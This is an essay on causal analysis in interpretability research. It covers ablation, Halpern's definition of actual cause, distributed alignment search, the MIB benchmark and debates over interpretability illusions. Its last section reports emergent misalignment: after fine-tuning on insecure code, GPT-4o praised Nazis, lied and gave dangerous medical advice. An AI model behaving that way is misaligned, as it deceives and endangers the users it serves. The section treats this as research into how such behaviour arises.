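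These results weaken the case for calling backup heads an example of preemption. Billy's rock contributes nothing when Suzy's breaks the bottle, whereas a counterweight makes the answer less likely in every ordinary run. But three of the ten heads did not follow the pattern, and Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 units because those units write words connected with truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not carry over to other parts of a model. They claim a straight-line response only for doses between −1 and 1. Their test shows that the response is smooth, but it could still be a curve.

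### Looking for simultaneous causes

In 2024 Mueller wrote that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He thought it probably exists, because redundancy is common in trained networks. Researchers can prune many of a network's weights without hurting performance much, and one earlier study had found redundant information about syntactic agreement. But redundant information need not mean redundant causes, because a network may not use every copy, as with R in the toy model of agreement.

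To establish overdetermination, a researcher would need to show that two components are both active in the ordinary run, that either can sustain the behaviour without the other, and that the behaviour fails when both are removed. The researcher would also need to show that neither component blocks the other's effect later in the model.

Chen and colleagues come closest to such a demonstration. They report that the OR gates in language-model circuits typically link several backup paths for the same function. But a path can be active in the ordinary run and still have no effect on the output, like a second rock still in the air when the first breaks the bottle. Sorting connections by noising and denoising does not distinguish this case from one where both paths affect the output, like two rocks that hit the bottle together.

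*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports experiments that suppressed small groups of features inside a model. As the 20 features most specific to expressing possibility were scaled down, the model gradually stopped expressing uncertainty, and its accuracy fell from 99 per cent to 0. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent at every setting when the researchers did the same to the 20 features most specific to necessity. Overdetermination would produce this second result, but so would a default towards confident statements that many shared features support and that doesn't need any of these 20. The researchers interpret the result as such a default.

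Ablating components together gives a more direct test. With an OR gate, ablating either input alone has an effect of 0 and ablating both has an effect of 1, so the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones. With an AND gate, each separate ablation has an effect of 1 and so does the joint one, which is therefore less than the sum. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) ablated the ten components most responsible for inflated confidence in a Qwen and a Llama model. The joint effect was much larger than that of any single component but well below the sum of all ten, as one would expect if the components depend on each other or lie along the same route. Interchangeable causes would have given a joint effect larger than the sum.

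### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

If the simple counterfactual test fails for Suzy and Billy, one response is to improve it. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has worked on this for two decades, at first with Judea Pearl. Under his modified 2015 definition, a set of variables is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

1. The variables had the values in question, and the outcome occurred.
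2. The outcome would have been different if the variables had had other values, possibly with some further variables held at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The definition departs from Lewis's test in its second condition. In the preemption example, setting A to 0 activates the backup and leaves the output unchanged. If one holds the backup at its actual value of 0 while setting A to 0, the output goes to 0, so A is an actual cause. Suzy's throw likewise counts as a cause once one holds fixed that Billy's rock never touched the bottle. The signal U is not a cause, because no change to U turns the output off while A is on.

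For the OR gate, setting A to 0 doesn't change the output, even with B held at its actual value of 1. Setting both to 0 turns the gate off, so the actual cause is the pair, and neither input is a cause by itself. For the AND gate, each input is a cause by itself. So even with Halpern's definition, a researcher who tests only individual components, and not sets of them, will miss everything the network does through OR gates.

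In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to measure how responsible each variable is for an outcome. A variable's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must be changed before the outcome depends on it. Each input of the AND gate has a responsibility of 1, and each input of the OR gate has a responsibility of 1/2. If any one of ten heads were enough, each would have a responsibility of 1/10, although ablating any one of them alone would have no effect.

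An imaginary bank in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the definition applies to automated decisions. The bank checks the credit of male applicants and immediately refuses everyone else. Alice, a woman with bad credit, is refused. If she were a man, she would fail the credit check, and if her credit were good, the bank would still refuse her, so neither her gender nor her credit passes the simple test. But if we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, changing her gender gets her the loan, while changing her credit does not. Her gender is therefore the actual cause, which matches what most people would say.

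After surveying the literature, the philosophers L. A. Paul and Ned Hall concluded in 2013 that no account of causation had yet succeeded. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, quote this conclusion and propose their own definition. It gives the intuitive answer in the 25 diagrams they tried, but they do not claim that it covers every case in the literature.

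### The cost of finding actual causes

Identifying actual causes exactly takes a lot of computation. The search can change each variable, hold it at its actual value or let it follow from the others, so the number of combinations grows roughly as 3 to the power of the number of variables. That is about 2.3 × 10^13 combinations for 28 variables, and about 5 × 10^68 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small if each head is treated as either on or off.

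The algorithm in Strobel, Azeem and Leue's *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) avoids trying every combination. It treats many combinations as one region and calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output across it. If the bounds rule out a change in the prediction, the algorithm discards the region. If they guarantee a change, it records a cause. Otherwise it splits the region and repeats the calculation.

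With a limit of three minutes per case, the algorithm finished every test with up to 28 variables. A third of the runs timed out at 30 variables, and all of them did at 34. At 20 variables, the new algorithm took a median of 5.8 seconds, while trying every combination took 92 seconds. At 22 variables, trying every combination never finished. Making the network larger hardly affected the running time, which depends mainly on the number of variables.

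The results also suggest that joint causes can be large. If Strobel and colleagues had considered only causes with up to eight variables, they would have kept 59 per cent of those that a full search found. The rest were sets of nine or more variables that had to change together. These tests used artificial networks and yes-or-no variables, so they give no estimate for language models.

Urbaniak and colleagues use an approximate method that samples possible causes and sets of variables to hold fixed, and produces a score instead of a yes or no. In their tests, an exact search ran out of time at 17 variables, while sampling could handle somewhere between 73 and 145 variables within an hour and picked the right cause 85 per cent of the time up to 89 variables. Sampling can miss a cause that shows up only under rare conditions, and in the worst case finding it takes as much work as the exact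 search.

Both methods look for causes among the variables of a causal model that somebody supplies, such as a loan applicant's income and expenses, not among a transformer's heads and neurons. Urbaniak and colleagues' largest problems had about as many variables as GPT-2 Small has heads, but their accuracy figure covers only much smaller problems. A modern model has many thousands of heads and millions of neurons.

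### Dependence along a chain

Changing one component at a time can also mislead researchers who trace a behaviour back through several steps. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have lived without it. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive, so each step in a chain can depend on the one before it even when the last step does not depend on the first.

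Let F be 1 if the boulder falls, K be 1 if the hiker ducks and L be 1 if the hiker lives:

K := F

L := max(1 − F, K)

When F is 1, so are K and L. Setting K to 0 while F is 1 makes L 0. Setting F to 0 makes K 0 but leaves L at 1, because the boulder both creates the danger and prompts the escape.

Such cancellation can easily happen in a network because a component can affect the output along several routes. Suppose component A raises signal B by 1, each unit of B raises D by 2, and A also lowers D by 2 through a route that bypasses B. Ablating A then leaves D unchanged, even though D depends on B and B depends on A.

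Halpern has given conditions under which dependence does carry over. For example, it carries over if A can bring about every value of B and every route from A to the output passes through B. Mueller thinks single neurons and heads will seldom meet these conditions, because many neurons influence B and most routes go around it. A layer's entire running list meets the second condition, but it is too large a unit to explain much.

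### The succession feature in Pythia-70M

A circuit search that keeps only components with an effect on the final output can leave out the causes of the circuit's intermediate steps. Mueller demonstrated this on Pythia-70M, an open language model with about 70 million weights. Samuel Marks and colleagues had earlier studied how this model continues numbered lists, for example by predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. They built their circuit from the features of sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations using many units, only a few of which are active at once. They found that the model combines two mechanisms, one that copies elements from earlier in the list and one that promotes the next item in a sequence.

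The second mechanism depended on a layer 3 attention feature that responds to succession in general. This feature had no incoming connections in the circuit, so the circuit did not explain how the model gets from the digits in the text to the idea of "next".

Mueller repeated Marks and colleagues' search, changing only the target from the model's prediction to the activation of the succession feature. Testing nearly 600,000 features individually would have taken too long, so he used gradients to estimate the effect of setting each one to zero and kept those whose estimated effect was above a fixed cutoff.

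The new circuit contained causes that were missing from the old one. Layer 0 features for particular numbers feed layer 1 features for sequences of numbers in any order, which feed layer 2 features for increasing sequences. A parallel chain runs from features for commas in general to features for commas inside lists of numbers. The inputs also showed that the succession feature responds mainly to numbers, which was not clear from the old circuit.

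The study covers one behaviour in a very small model, and Mueller labelled the features by hand. He calls it an anecdote. Changing the target also changes the question from why the model predicts "4" to why one feature is active, so a component of the second circuit may not matter for the prediction. The new target avoids the problem of non-transitivity, but the search still estimates each feature's effect separately. If two features in layer 2 could each have activated the succession feature, the search would probably have missed both.

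The search also picked up features that respond to numbers in a certain citation format, which may reflect the sampled texts more than how the model counts. Keeping causes that matter only locally brings in features like these, and a circuit that contained all such causes would be too large to read.

### Remedies, and the reply that effects add up

Mueller recommends that researchers keep some of these local causes and treat each connection in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it joins. He would control the circuit's size with more varied prompts, which also help separate causes that look redundant on a narrow sample. For example, one neuron may respond to geographical terms and another to political ones. Both may help predict the name of a country, and questions that mix geography and politics will not show the difference between them.

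For redundant causes, he recommends injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones. Injection would find both inputs of an OR gate and the backup B in the preemption example, which ablation alone can miss. But it can also produce false positives, because a strong enough push on a component may change the output even if the component never reaches that value on any text, as with S = 5 in the toy model of agreement. Researchers can limit this risk by injecting only values that the component takes on real inputs.

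Another option is to search over groups of components, adding one at a time. This suits preemption, where a researcher can ablate a known primary component and see which others begin to matter. It suits overdetermination less well, because if any one of ten heads is enough, the first nine ablations have no effect and the researcher can't tell from the results which head to remove next. Mueller therefore suggests building small artificial networks with overdetermination and preemption, so that researchers can test search methods on cases where they know the answer.

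Researchers who decompose weights face a related problem. Suppose that one part of a network adds 2 to D and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves D unchanged, so they look unimportant, but removing either one alone would change D by 2. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition and the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) both avoid this by using many partial ablations. Partial ablations also prevent a decomposition from treating both inputs of an OR gate as unimportant, but it could still treat one of them that way.

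One might reply that the whole problem comes from treating causes as on or off. Activations are continuous, and several causes of one effect in a network usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference that a careful search will find. Mueller accepts that this is often so, but says it remains unclear in which settings researchers would miss simultaneous causes. The linear fits in Ahmad and colleagues' study give the reply some support, since the units they studied respond in proportion to the signal instead of switching on.

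But researchers usually set a cutoff and count only the components with larger effects as the circuit. In the network with a hundred equal signals, a cutoff of 0.1 on the change in D would exclude all of them. Mueller adds that some kinds of information may be more redundant than others, in which case a cutoff selectively hides the more redundant kinds.

Effects also stop adding up when a unit saturates. Suppose a unit's input is −2 with no components active, and each of two components adds 4 when active. The unit's output is the logistic function of its input, 1/(1 + e^(−input)), which levels off near 1.

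both components active: input 6, output 0.998

one component active: input 2, output 0.881

neither active: input −2, output 0.119

Ablating either component alone lowers the output by 0.12, but ablating both lowers it by 0.88, almost four times the sum of the separate effects. A search that tests components one at a time with a cutoff of 0.2 would therefore drop both from the circuit. A researcher could catch that error by ablating all the discarded components together. If the search had dropped only one of the two, the same check would lower the output by only 0.12, and the circuit would look nearly complete.

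## Which units should be treated as possible causes?

Halpern's definition, ablation and patching all pick out causes from a list of variables that someone has to choose first. A researcher who ablates the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small one by one can find the head with the largest effect, but can't discover that the cause is a pattern spread over several neurons, because no such pattern was on the list.

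Researchers can divide the same activations into candidates in many ways. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and has to carry two facts. Let s be −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and let t be 1 in present-tense text and −1 in past-tense text. Training has mixed the two facts:

n1 := s + t

n2 := s − t

A singular subject in present-tense text gives n1 = 0 and n2 = −2. A plural subject in past-tense text gives n1 = 0 and n2 = 2. If a researcher patches one neuron at a time from the plural prompt into the singular one, patching n1 does nothing and patching n2 changes both number and tense, although each neuron depends equally on both. But (n1 + n2)/2 always equals s, the subject's number. If the researcher patches only that quantity and keeps (n1 − n2)/2 fixed, the activations become n1 = 2 and n2 = 0, the values for a plural subject in present-tense text, so only the number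 changes.

If we plot the two activations as the coordinates of a point, (n1 + n2)/2 measures how far along a diagonal the point lies. Interpretability researchers call such a line a direction, and they call several directions together a subspace. A single neuron is a special case, a direction along one axis.

### What each kind of unit shows and hides

Neurons are the easiest units to use because researchers don't have to fit anything to find them. A transformer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, so each neuron is a real step in the arithmetic. This makes findings about neurons easy to state and check, such as Ferrando and Costa-jussà's finding that one neuron in Gemma promotes plural verbs when positive and singular verbs when negative. But studying neurons one at a time hides mixtures like the one above.

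An attention head moves information between positions, so swapping its output can show where in the text information came from and where it went. But one head can carry several signals at once. *MIB* (2025), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of tasks, models and scores that includes a test of this on GPT-2 Small. Four of the model's heads help it avoid repeating a name it has already used twice, and they carry both the identity of that name and its position. When the researchers had to assign whole heads to signals, the best assignment gave three heads to position and one to identity. Letting each signal occupy a subspace within the heads fit better, reducing the mean squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for identity.

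A larger unit is the entire running list at one layer and position. Swapping it nearly always works at some layer and position, because at some depth the list contains everything the model needs for its answer. The swap shows which position holds the information and by which layer it has arrived, but it also moves every other fact in the list, so the unit is far from proportional.

Researchers can also treat the connections between components as the units. The benchmark compares circuits of connections with circuits of whole components by keeping between 0.1 per cent and all of the network and measuring how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's at each size. A score of 0 means a perfect match, and random circuits score about 0.7. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, a fast approximation scored 0.14 with connections and 0.33 with whole components.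 Part of the gap arises because including a component counts as including all of its outgoing connections. The benchmark's other measure gives higher scores to circuits that favour the right answer more strongly, and on the same task components scored 1.87 and connections 1.05.

Directions and subspaces can separate facts that share the same neurons. But there are infinitely many of them, so a researcher can't test each one and needs a procedure for proposing candidates.

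### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder proposes directions without anyone having decided what to look for. Researchers train it to reproduce a layer's activations from a large set of features, most of them inactive on any one input. In the standard version, each feature has a direction for reading the activations x and a direction for writing them back:

activation of feature i = max(0, read direction i · x + constant)

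reconstruction = sum of (activation of feature i × write direction i) + constant

loss = |x − reconstruction|² + λ × (sum of all feature activations)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The factor λ sets how strongly training penalizes the use of features. Raising λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features at once, which makes each one easier to interpret but leaves more of the activations unexplained.

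Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "commas inside lists of numbers". The method can find a candidate cause that nobody had thought of. But the training objective rewards features for reproducing the activations, whether or not later layers use what the features represent. In the toy model of agreement, an autoencoder could find a good feature for R, the unused copy of the noun's number. The result also depends on λ, the number of features and the training text, so people make choices here too, but at an earlier stage.

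### Swapping a carried digit

A standard way to test whether part of a network represents a certain quantity is to write down a simple causal model of how the task could be done, then map parts of the network to the model's variables. This model is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on its variables has the same effects as intervening on the corresponding parts of the network.

*MIB* includes a task of adding two-digit numbers. The causal model adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if the sum is 10 or more, and then adds the tens digits and any carried 1. For 17 + 25, the ones digits make 12, so the causal model writes 2 and carries 1. The tens are then 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 42.

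Suppose someone claims that a certain subspace holds the carried digit. An interchange intervention tests this claim with two inputs, a base and a source.

1. Run the causal model on the source, 30 + 47. The ones digits make 7, so the carried digit is 0.
2. Run the causal model on the base, 17 + 25, but with the carried digit set to 0. The ones digit of the answer is still 2, and the tens are 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the predicted answer is 32.
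3. Run the network on the source and save the activations in the subspace.
4. Run the network on the base with those activations in place of its own, and see whether it answers 32.

Only 32 counts as a match, not 42 (the right answer to the base) or 77 (the right answer to the source). The network answers 32 only if the swap changes the carried digit and nothing else in the sum.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer. The network's answers in this table are invented.

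| Base | Source | Carried digit in source | Predicted answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 30 + 47 | 17 + 25 | 1 | 87 | 87 |
| 17 + 25 | 38 + 14 | 1 | 42 | 42 |
| 61 + 22 | 46 + 38 | 1 | 93 | 83 |

The accuracy is three out of four. But the match on 38 + 14 is weak evidence, because both sums carry a 1 and the answer would have been 42 even if the swap had done nothing. About half of randomly chosen pairs are like this.

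The benchmark therefore makes half of its pairs random and chooses the other half so that the answer has to change. A swap with no effect would score about 25 per cent on this mixture. But in one of the chosen pairs, the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71. Changing the base's carried digit to 0 gives 82, which is also the source's answer, so a swap that transferred the whole sum would give the expected result too. If most of the chosen pairs are like that, a subspace could score around 50 per cent without isolating the carried digit.

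### How a subspace is learned

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for the subspace that makes such swaps succeed. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it for variables that are spread over many neurons. For a single direction v, scaled to length 1, the swap is

new activations = base activations + (v · source activations − v · base activations) × v

In the example with two mixed neurons, v is the diagonal, so both of its entries are 1/√2. The base activations (0, −2) give v · base = −√2, and the source activations (0, 2) give v · source = √2. Multiplying the difference, 2√2, by v gives (2, 2), and adding this to the base activations gives (2, 0), as before.

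DAS starts with a random direction, or several at right angles to each other. It performs the swap on many training pairs and measures how much probability the network gives to the answer the causal model predicts. It then adjusts the directions slightly to raise this probability, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed. Finally, researchers measure accuracy on pairs they did not use in training.

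Researchers who use distributed alignment search (DAS) have to choose the causal model, the variable, the layer, the position in the text and the number of directions. DAS only finds the directions that best fit those choices.

### What the benchmark found

*MIB* compares five kinds of unit on the running list: the whole list, selected entries of the list, selected features from publicly available sparse autoencoders, selected principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and a subspace learned with DAS. The researchers selected the entries, features and principal components by training a filter to find the units whose swaps best matched the causal model.

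The multiple-choice task shows why a successful swap has to be specific. The causal model computes the position of the right option among four, then looks up the letter printed there. Suppose the options in the base are labelled Q, R, S and T, with R correct, and those in the source are labelled H, J, K and L, with L correct. Swapping in the source's position should make the network answer T, the fourth letter in the base, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer L.

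In another task, the researchers ask the model questions about a city, such as which continent Paris is on. Swapping in the continent from another city should change the model's answer about the continent but not its answers about country or language.

The table shows the average accuracy over all layers in per cent, with the best layer in brackets.

| Unit | Position of the right option (Gemma 2 2B) | Continent of a city (Gemma 2 2B) | Carried digit (Llama 3.1 8B) |
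|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace learned with DAS | 77 (93) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
| Selected entries | 63 (84) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Selected principal components | 52 (81) | 63 (70) | 37 (56) |
| Whole list | 44 (77) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best on average in nearly every test. This is unsurprising, because only DAS used the causal model to construct its units rather than just to select them. Autoencoder features did no better than plain entries of the list. This is evidence against using these particular autoencoders to find variables that a researcher can already name, but not against using them to discover variables that nobody has named.

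Swapping the whole list looks much better if one reports only its best layer and an easy variable. In Gemma, it transferred the answer letter in 100 per cent of cases at the best layer, against 97 per cent for DAS. For position, it reached 77 per cent at its best layer, against 93 per cent for DAS. DAS can in principle be as crude as a whole-list swap, so a high score on one variable shows little unless the same method also keeps other variables apart.

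No method did well on the carried digit. In Gemma the average scores ran from 29 to 33 per cent, which the researchers regard as chance, and in Llama they found only faint signs of success. The models' scores probably differ because Llama reads a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma reads each digit separately. The poor scores could mean either that the models don't add by carrying a 1, or that they represent the carried digit in a form that none of these units can capture.

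### A swap that works through an unused route

DAS adjusts a subspace until swapping it has the desired effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it can succeed with a subspace that plays no part in the network's ordinary computation. Their small example has three hidden units and simply copies its input:

H1 := x

H2 := 0

H3 := x

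output := 0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3

H1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. H2 could change the output, but it is 0 on every input, so it is dormant. Only H3 both varies with the input and affects the output.

Suppose x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching H1 alone gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching H2 alone changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. Patching along the diagonal between H1 and H2 does change the output. The source is higher by 4 in H1 and by 0 in H2, and projecting this difference onto the diagonal adds 2 to each. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the source. This patch reproduces the source's output for any pair of inputs, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent, which would suggest that the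 network stores x along this diagonal.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The diagonal carries information about the input through H1 and affects the output through H2, which is 0 for every ordinary input. Setting both H1 and H2 to 0 would expose the problem, because the output would stay the same for every ordinary input. Removing only the diagonal would not, because it leaves the hidden units at (x/2, −x/2, x) and the output at 0, which wrongly suggests that the network needs the diagonal.

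A neuron layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but adds its result to a list of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions among its neurons have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues argue that an illusory subspace is likely to exist in every neuron layer between two components when one passes a signal to the other. In GPT-2 Small, they used DAS to find a direction in a neuron layer that seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task.

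Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) still accept subspace patching as a method. In GPT-2 small, they found a single direction that encodes the position of a name in the sentence, and supported the finding with further experiments on how the model produces and uses that signal. They also think that patching the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than patching inside neuron layers.

### The reply

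In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They accept the arithmetic but describe it differently. In the small example, 2 × H2 is the same as (H1 + H2) − (H1 − H2). On ordinary inputs both brackets equal x, so

output = x − x + x

On this reading, the network holds three copies of x, two of which cancel. The diagonal patch replaces one of the cancelling copies, which changes the output. Wu and colleagues consider this a fact about how the network represents its input that interpretability methods ought to find.

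Makelov and colleagues had already considered this reading. They agree that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but find it implausible that so many neuron layers contain pairs of copies that cancel perfectly. The two groups disagree about whether a quantity counts as part of a network's computation when it has no net effect on the output for any ordinary input. The diagonal is as good as H3 for controlling the output, but H3 is a much better answer to the question of how the network produces its ordinary outputs, since the output depends on H1 and H2 only when an experimenter intervenes.

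Wu and colleagues also criticise Makelov and colleagues' test for illusions. The test splits a direction into a part that the next layer uses and a part that it doesn't use, then checks whether patching the used part alone still works. Wu and colleagues apply it to H3, which everyone accepts as a genuine cause and whose used part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When x goes from 1 to 5, patching the used part gives an output of only 1.8, while patching H3 gives 5, so the test would reject H3.

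This objection is weaker than it looks. Wu and colleagues note that the original test rescales the used part to length 1, and they expect this to make the discrepancy worse. In this network, rescaling removes the discrepancy. Patching along the rescaled direction gives 5, but so does patching along the misleading diagonal, because both have the same used part after rescaling. The rescaled test therefore doesn't distinguish between the two here, and the example doesn't show how well the test works on a real network.

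Wu and colleagues' strongest objection concerns the evidence from GPT-2. The directions that Makelov and colleagues found in neuron layers had interchange intervention accuracies between 0.0 and 4.2 per cent, while the model gets the ordinary task right 91.6 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues took this to mean that the search had found no relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured the proportional fall in the logit difference between the two names. If a patch lowers that difference from 3 to 1, the fall is 67 per cent, but the accuracy is 0 because the model still prefers the same name. The patches did affect the model, but they would have misled few researchers who require high accuracy. This limits what the experiments show about practice, but it does not refute the argument from the small network.

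### What if the mapping can take any shape?

The poor results for the carried digit are a reason to try more flexible units. A direction is a weighted sum, and a network might store a variable in a form that no weighted sum recovers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes new methods submitted to the benchmark, including one team's addition of non-linear functions to DAS during training. On the questions about cities in Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler of the team's two methods raised average accuracy from 75 to 84 per cent for continent, from 58 to 70 for country and from 63 to 72 for language. On the carried digit it scored 53 per cent, against 54 for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the network, and ask for more controls.

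Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping between a network and an algorithm may be any reversible function, under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm that gives the right answers is a causal abstraction of every network that does. The most important assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that at every layer each possible output can be produced by some setting of the activations. Under these conditions, a perfect interchange score doesn't distinguish one correct algorithm from another.

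Verb agreement gives a simplified version of the reasoning. Suppose that a network gives every prompt its own pattern of activations, in no sensible order. The mapping can label each pattern, for example as "singular, manager" or "plural, singer". Swapping the number might change "singular, manager" to "plural, manager". The mapping then has to translate the new label back into activations, and these can be any activations that happen to make the network output "are". The rule that plural subjects take "are" is therefore in the mapping, since the network supplies only a distinct pattern for each prompt and some way of producing each verb.

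Sutter and colleagues checked that such mappings can be learned, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights and sentences in which the model has to choose between two names. With a flexible mapping, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on untrained models with random weights. It was also high for the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer mapping matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every step from the start. Linear mappings scored almost perfectly only at the end of training, roughly in line with the model's own performance.

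A flexible mapping can also hide differences between layers. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of inputs, linear mappings found the relevant variables easily in the early layers but much less well in the third. With non-linear mappings, the variables seemed equally easy to find in every layer. The exception was an algorithm that stored a copy of the first input, whose accuracy stayed near 50 per cent whatever the mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a mapping that was too small, since the network does seem to hold the information.

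The theorem proves that a perfect mapping exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the mapping from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their mappings on names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check, and so is testing on an untrained copy of the network. If a method finds a variable as readily in random weights as in trained ones, finding it is not evidence that the network learned the variable in training.

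Restricting the search to linear mappings avoids the problem, but only by assuming that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store some concepts in other ways. They advise using linear mappings where there is reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, they advise weighing a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, though they know of no principled rule for doing so. The linear mappings were also somewhat suspect, since their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own.

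### Several explanations for one network

Even with simple mappings and perfect scores, the evidence may fit several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list and test every candidate explanation. They tried both of the usual strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. More than one algorithm passed the interchange tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different subspaces.

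The copying network above shows that one algorithm, "store x, then output it", can match two subspaces. Swapping either H3 or the diagonal between H1 and H2 gives the predicted output every time, so the two have the same interchange accuracy.

Two algorithms can also share a variable. In two-digit addition, one way to get the carried digit is to check whether the ones digits add up to 10 or more. Another is to work out the ones digit of the answer first, and carry a 1 if it is smaller than the ones digit of the first number. For 17 + 25, the answer ends in 2, which is smaller than 7, so the carried digit is 1. Both methods always give the same carried digit, so swapping that digit cannot distinguish them.

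A different swap can distinguish the two algorithms. Suppose the ones digit of the answer to 30 + 49, which is 9, is put into 17 + 25. If the network decides whether to carry by adding the ones digits of the inputs, it still carries a 1 and answers 49. If it decides by comparing the answer's ones digit with the 7 in 17, it doesn't carry, because 9 is larger than 7, and it answers 39. The two algorithms therefore belong to what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class only until someone runs this second experiment.

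Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks on simple tasks, so their results don't show how many rival explanations would remain for a large model. A large model has more parts that could appear in alternative explanations, but a varied task also gives researchers more ways to tell explanations apart.

### How much of the choice is subjective?

Some researchers conclude that the choice of variables is unavoidably subjective, because causal inference requires well-defined variables but can't supply them. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has similarly argued that asking whether obesity causes death is too vague until someone specifies how people would gain or lose the weight, because diet, surgery and illness have different effects. "Honesty" in a language model is at least as vague. Two researchers who define it differently are studying different causes, and patching can't show which definition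 is right. Automatic methods also depend on judgement, since somebody has to choose the training text and the penalty λ for a sparse autoencoder and decide whether a feature's label fits. On this view, researchers should publish how they defined and checked their variables as carefully as they publish their code.

That recommendation is sound, and people do propose the variables, but some proposals are better than others. Anyone can define a variable called the carried digit, but the benchmark's methods could not find one in Gemma 2 2B. The position of the right option in a multiple-choice question passed with 93 per cent at the best layer. People invented both variables, but they had no control over these results.

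The theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that the tests depend on assumptions, but researchers can state and share those assumptions. If two researchers accept linear mappings, new names in the test set and a comparison with an untrained network, they can disagree about which variable to look for and still agree on whether a particular one has been found. Someone who rejects linear mappings can argue against that assumption separately, using evidence about how networks store information.

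Shared tests also can't separate H3 from the diagonal without a further rule that a cause has to matter in ordinary runs, and researchers who only want to control the output have no reason to adopt that rule. The tests can't rule out a better variable either. For two-digit addition, the benchmark tests only the algorithm children learn at school. A network trained to predict text may have learned a different one, whose variables won't be tested until someone proposes them.

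## Does the cause lie in the prompt, the activations, the weights or the training data?

The carried digit and the other variables in the benchmark are all in a network's activations. Researchers can also look for the cause of a behaviour in the prompt, the weights or the training data. For a behaviour called emergent misalignment, different teams have named a cause in each of these places.

A model is misaligned when it works against the people it is supposed to help. This misalignment is emergent when training on one narrow, flawed task makes the model behave badly far outside that task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they continued its training on a small additional dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes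 praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

### Changing the training data

Betley and colleagues looked for the cause of a model's broad misalignment by comparing the insecure-code dataset it was trained on with two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Neither control set made the model broadly misaligned. The starting model, the training procedure and the test questions stayed the same, so the difference had to come from the data. The insecure code could not be the cause by itself, since the second control set also contained it. Betley and colleagues suggested that the original dataset implies a malicious author, and that an innocent request removes the implication.

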